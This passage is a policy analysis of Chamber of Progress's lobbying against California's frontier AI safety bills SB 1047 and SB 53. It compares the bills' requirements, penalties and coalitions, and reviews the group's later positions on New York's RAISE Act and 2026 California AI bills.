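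For comparison, TechNet, another trade association, announced OpenAI and the data company Scale AI as new members, and opposed SB 53 unless amended. If OpenAI belonged to TechNet in 2025, the group took a harder line than OpenAI did in its own public statements. Such gaps are common because a trade association's positions have to serve many members, so on its own this is weak evidence that a company is using the group to say what it would rather not say itself.

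Chamber of Progress may have voiced objections to SB 53 that its funders preferred to leave to someone else. A large developer that publicly fought a safety disclosure law would risk its reputation and its relations with Newsom, whereas an association can call for a veto with little risk to any one member. The absence of frontier developers from the opposition lists and the group's persistence both fit this reading. The objections that remained strong after September, about trade secrets and lawsuits, mattered most to the largest companies.

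The group may instead have opposed the bill because its staff thought it was bad policy. It had offered conditional support to the spring version and backed CalCompute throughout. In 2026 it also supported SB 1159, so it does not oppose every bill with AI transparency in its title. Another hint is that the group's July letter criticized a compute-cost threshold that Wiener had already removed. Lawyers for a frontier developer would probably have caught that error, which suggests that no such company checked the letter closely. But none of this is strong evidence of independence. The spring version required little of developers, the CalCompute public computing cluster did not threaten their safety practices, and a company can encourage an association to oppose a bill without reading the association's letters.

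The two readings could both be true, since staff who sincerely distrust regulation may work for an association that companies fund because of that distrust. Correspondence with partners about the July letter or the veto request, or testimony from people who took part in the decision, could show whether any company pressed for the position. Organizations do not have to disclose such evidence in lobbying reports or tax returns.

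## How the 2025 opposition differed from the 2024 campaign against SB 1047

A year before SB 53 became law, Chamber of Progress fought Wiener's previous AI safety bill, SB 1047. SB 53 required far less of developers, so if the group had objected mainly to the particular burdens in SB 1047 that Wiener left out, its opposition should have softened.

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to adopt safety protocols, including cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis of SB 53. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a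 biological weapon. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 has no such ban, so a large developer can release any model that its own published framework allows.

Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors to check their compliance. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have issued guidance, set auditing standards and updated the rules on which models the law covered. Operators of computing clusters would have had to assess whether customers intended to train a covered model. The bill also included whistleblower protections and CalCompute, and Wiener carried versions of both into SB 53.

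SB 1047 capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first offense and 30 percent for a repeat. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in compute, so the maximum would have been more than $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for a repeat. For a $1 billion model, those maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, whatever the model cost.

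SB 1047's penalties applied when a model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, whereas SB 53's penalties apply when a large developer breaks its disclosure duties or its own framework.

### The 2024 campaign

Chamber of Progress (2024) set out its case against SB 1047 in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March, three weeks before the committee's hearing. Todd O'Boyle, the group's senior director for technology policy, wrote that the bill forced developers to engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". He called CalCompute "commendable" but said the bill's problems outweighed its benefits.

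At that stage SB 1047 required developers to make a "positive safety determination" before they began training a model, which CalChamber (2024) also complained about. O'Boyle's best argument in the letter was that this was practically impossible, because nobody can really know what a model will be able to do before training it. The bill that Newsom vetoed still required protocols before training, but it had developers assess critical harm before release, when they can test the finished model.

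O'Boyle was less convincing about liability for what other people did with a model. Under the passage quoted in the letter, a capability counts as hazardous even if it appears only after outside experts modify the model to demonstrate it. This is a sensible rule for judging a model's capabilities, since an attacker might make similar modifications. It does not by itself make a developer liable for someone else's misuse, so it hardly supports O'Boyle's prediction that this provision alone would halt the development of covered models.

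The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill on 2 April. Chamber of Progress later said it had raised concerns at hearings in both houses and throughout the amendment process, but did not specify which changes it had sought.

On 28 August, before the Assembly voted, Chamber of Progress and seven other groups asked Newsom for a veto. According to its press release, the others were the Bay Area Council, Context Fund, Engine, NetChoice, R Street Institute, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom. They called the harms the bill addressed "theoretical" and the damage to California's innovation economy "all too real", though the economic damage was also a prediction, since the bill had not taken effect. The groups also warned of compliance costs and uncertainty over which models the bill covered.

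The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 the same day, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. O'Boyle responded that the bill had "more in common with Blade Runner or The Terminator than the real world", as quoted in ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. The Senate's final vote came later and was 29–9, according to Wiener's office.

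Wiener had said earlier that week that if critics really thought the risks were fake, SB 1047 "should present no issue whatsoever". That was only partly right, because a developer would have had to pay for audits and safety protocols even if its models were harmless. His argument is stronger for SB 53, because most of the cost of complying is in writing and publishing documents.

### Arguments kept, dropped and added

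| Argument | Against SB 1047 in 2024 | Against SB 53 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The harms are speculative | "Theoretical" harms and "nightmare scenarios" | Doubts that the scenarios reflect what AI can do |
| The scope is unclear | Uncertainty over which models the bill covers | Vague definition of catastrophic risk; arbitrary compute-cost threshold |
| California will lose innovation | Development of covered models will halt; the largest developers will become entrenched | Costs for startups; development may leave the state; a chill on entrepreneurs |
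| The state should look at how people use AI | Regulate problematic users or applications instead of model developers | Base coverage on capabilities, deployment context and specific uses |
| Certification before training is unworkable | A main objection | Dropped, as SB 53 requires no certification |
| Publication exposes trade secrets and security weaknesses | Absent from the March letter | A main objection |
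| CalCompute is worthwhile | Yes | Yes |

Some of the wording also carried over from 2024, when O'Boyle complained that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm". In July 2025 the group objected that SB 53 required plans for "every conceivable misuse scenario". The complaint suited SB 1047 better, because that bill required precautions, while SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe the precautions they have chosen.

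The argument that the harms were speculative was also stronger in 2024. That August, ABC News reported that no existing model had reached SB 1047's threshold. By July 2025, OpenAI and Google had published warnings about what their own models could do.

Other arguments from 2025 are hard to reconcile with the group's earlier ones. O'Boyle had written that developers cannot know a model's capabilities before training, yet in 2025 the group wanted capabilities to help decide which developers the law covered. Under such a test, a company could start training without knowing whether the law applied to it. A policy analyst writing for the group objected that SB 53 penalized missing paperwork rather than tangible harm, but the group had also opposed SB 1047, which did penalize harm. O'Boyle had warned that SB 1047 would entrench the largest developers, but the group still wanted SB 53 vetoed after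 Wiener had placed most of its duties on those companies.

The inconsistencies in Chamber of Progress's objections make it hard to tell what kind of frontier safety law would have satisfied it. They don't prove bad faith, because the group was responding to different bills and could reasonably dislike both kinds of penalty.

### Tactics, allies and outcome

Chamber of Progress had longer to organize in 2024. It opposed SB 1047 from March, more than five months before the final votes, and had a coalition supporting its veto request before the Assembly voted. In 2025 it didn't register opposition until July, about two months before the final votes. Of its seven co-signers from 2024, only the Silicon Valley Leadership Group appeared on the Assembly committee's list of SB 53's opponents in September 2025.

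Chamber of Progress had fewer prominent allies against SB 53 than against SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047, as had former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and several other California members of Congress. None of the three companies appeared among SB 53's listed opponents. CalChamber, which had opposed SB 1047, asked for amendments to SB 53. Chamber of Progress registered outright opposition to both bills, so its position changed less than other critics' positions did as the legislation became milder.

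Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, but neither decision shows how much influence Chamber of Progress had. In his veto message, Newsom echoed the group's concern about how people use AI systems but rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve". *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53. Two of the most important concessions, on audits and on smaller models, matched what CalChamber and TechNet had requested at the July hearing. Chamber of Progress may have added to the pressure, but there is no evidence that it won those changes.

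### Whether the objections shrank with the bill

The group made milder predictions about SB 53 than about SB 1047, but it asked Newsom for a veto in both years. In March 2024 O'Boyle said SB 1047 would halt the development of covered models, while around the signing of SB 53 Singleton said only that the law "could send a chilling signal".

One can defend this as consistent. O'Boyle's broadest criticisms in 2024 were that SB 1047 regulated the developers of frontier models and that it did so because of disasters that had not happened. Both criticisms also applied to SB 53, and removing audits and lowering fines did not address them. The group's conditional support for the much lighter spring version of SB 53 fits this explanation.

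But the same defense largely supports the claim that the group would oppose any frontier safety law. If its basic objection is to regulating developers for what their models might do, no such law could satisfy it, however light. Its complaints about thresholds and redactions may have been sincere, but addressing them would probably not have changed its position.

A May 2025 coalition letter opposing New York's RAISE Act, another state bill on frontier AI safety, strengthens this reading. Chamber of Progress was the first signatory of the letter, which R Street Institute (2025) published. The signatories wanted rules on specific misuse "rather than broad, pre-emptive regulation of foundational models", together with industry best practices and enforcement of existing law. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* lists five of the eight organizations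 behind the 2024 veto request among the signatories.

Chamber of Progress had thus opposed regulating frontier models in New York about two months before Wiener added transparency rules to SB 53, which helps explain how quickly the group turned against the California bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Tech:NYC (2025), a New York technology association, welcomed the act's close alignment with California's law. The coalition's letter addressed an earlier version of the RAISE Act, so it does not show what Chamber of Progress thought of the version Hochul signed.

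### SB 1159 and the group's later record

In 2026 the group supported SB 1159, a California bill titled "Artificial intelligence: transparency and governance". The bill states that AI systems, autonomous agents and robots do not count as "persons" under laws that let people request public records or comment on government decisions (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). Despite its title, it does not require AI developers to disclose anything about their models. Its author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, was responding to incidents such as the more than 20,000 AI-generated comments that a Southern California air quality agency received on its plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. The committee's proposed amendments would let people use AI for their own comments and requests, within reasonable limits on volume, and outlaw using it to pretend that a real person had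 taken part.

The Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) did not list Chamber of Progress among SB 1159's supporters in March, but the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee (2026) did two weeks later. Neither that committee's analysis nor the Assembly's gives the group's reasons. Housing policy is one possible motive. The bill amends California's environmental review law, and Cabaldon cited a British service that uses AI to generate objections to planning applications. California YIMBY, which campaigns for more housing, also supported the bill, and CalMatters records lobbyists for Chamber of Progress testifying at housing committee hearings that year. Supporting the bill required little sacrifice from AI developers. The Assembly passed it 74–0 and the Senate gave final approval 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), so the group's support is almost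 no evidence of whether it would accept a law like SB 53.

Chamber of Progress had long said that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI instead of models, so its positions on bills about particular uses are more revealing. CalMatters lists it as opposing 2026 bills on automated decisions in employment (SB 947), notice of job losses caused by technology (SB 951) and surveillance pricing (AB 2564). Newsom signed SB 947 and SB 951 that September. They were part of a package that bars employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or fire workers and requires them to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). The group may have objected to how legislators drafted these bills, and its recorded positions may predate amendments. Still, those positions weaken the claim that it would readily support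 regulation of specific uses of AI.

Chamber of Progress's position on two auditing laws that Newsom signed the same month would be a better test of its views on AI oversight. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that SB 813 sets criteria for independent AI verification organizations and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. BSA, which had signed the letter against the RAISE Act with Chamber of Progress, opposed both bills, while OpenAI supported them.

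Chamber of Progress's letters do not make clear whether it supports federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state AI laws. CalChamber argued in 2024 that the federal government was already the appropriate place to deal with AI safety. O'Boyle's March 2024 letter mentioned neither Congress nor preemption, and none of the group's four main objections to SB 53 in July 2025 was that states should not regulate the subject. The group's opposition to the California and New York bills is therefore better evidence that it dislikes rules for model developers than that it prefers federal rules. The complaint that SB 1047 regulated developers instead of users would apply equally to a federal law that did the same.
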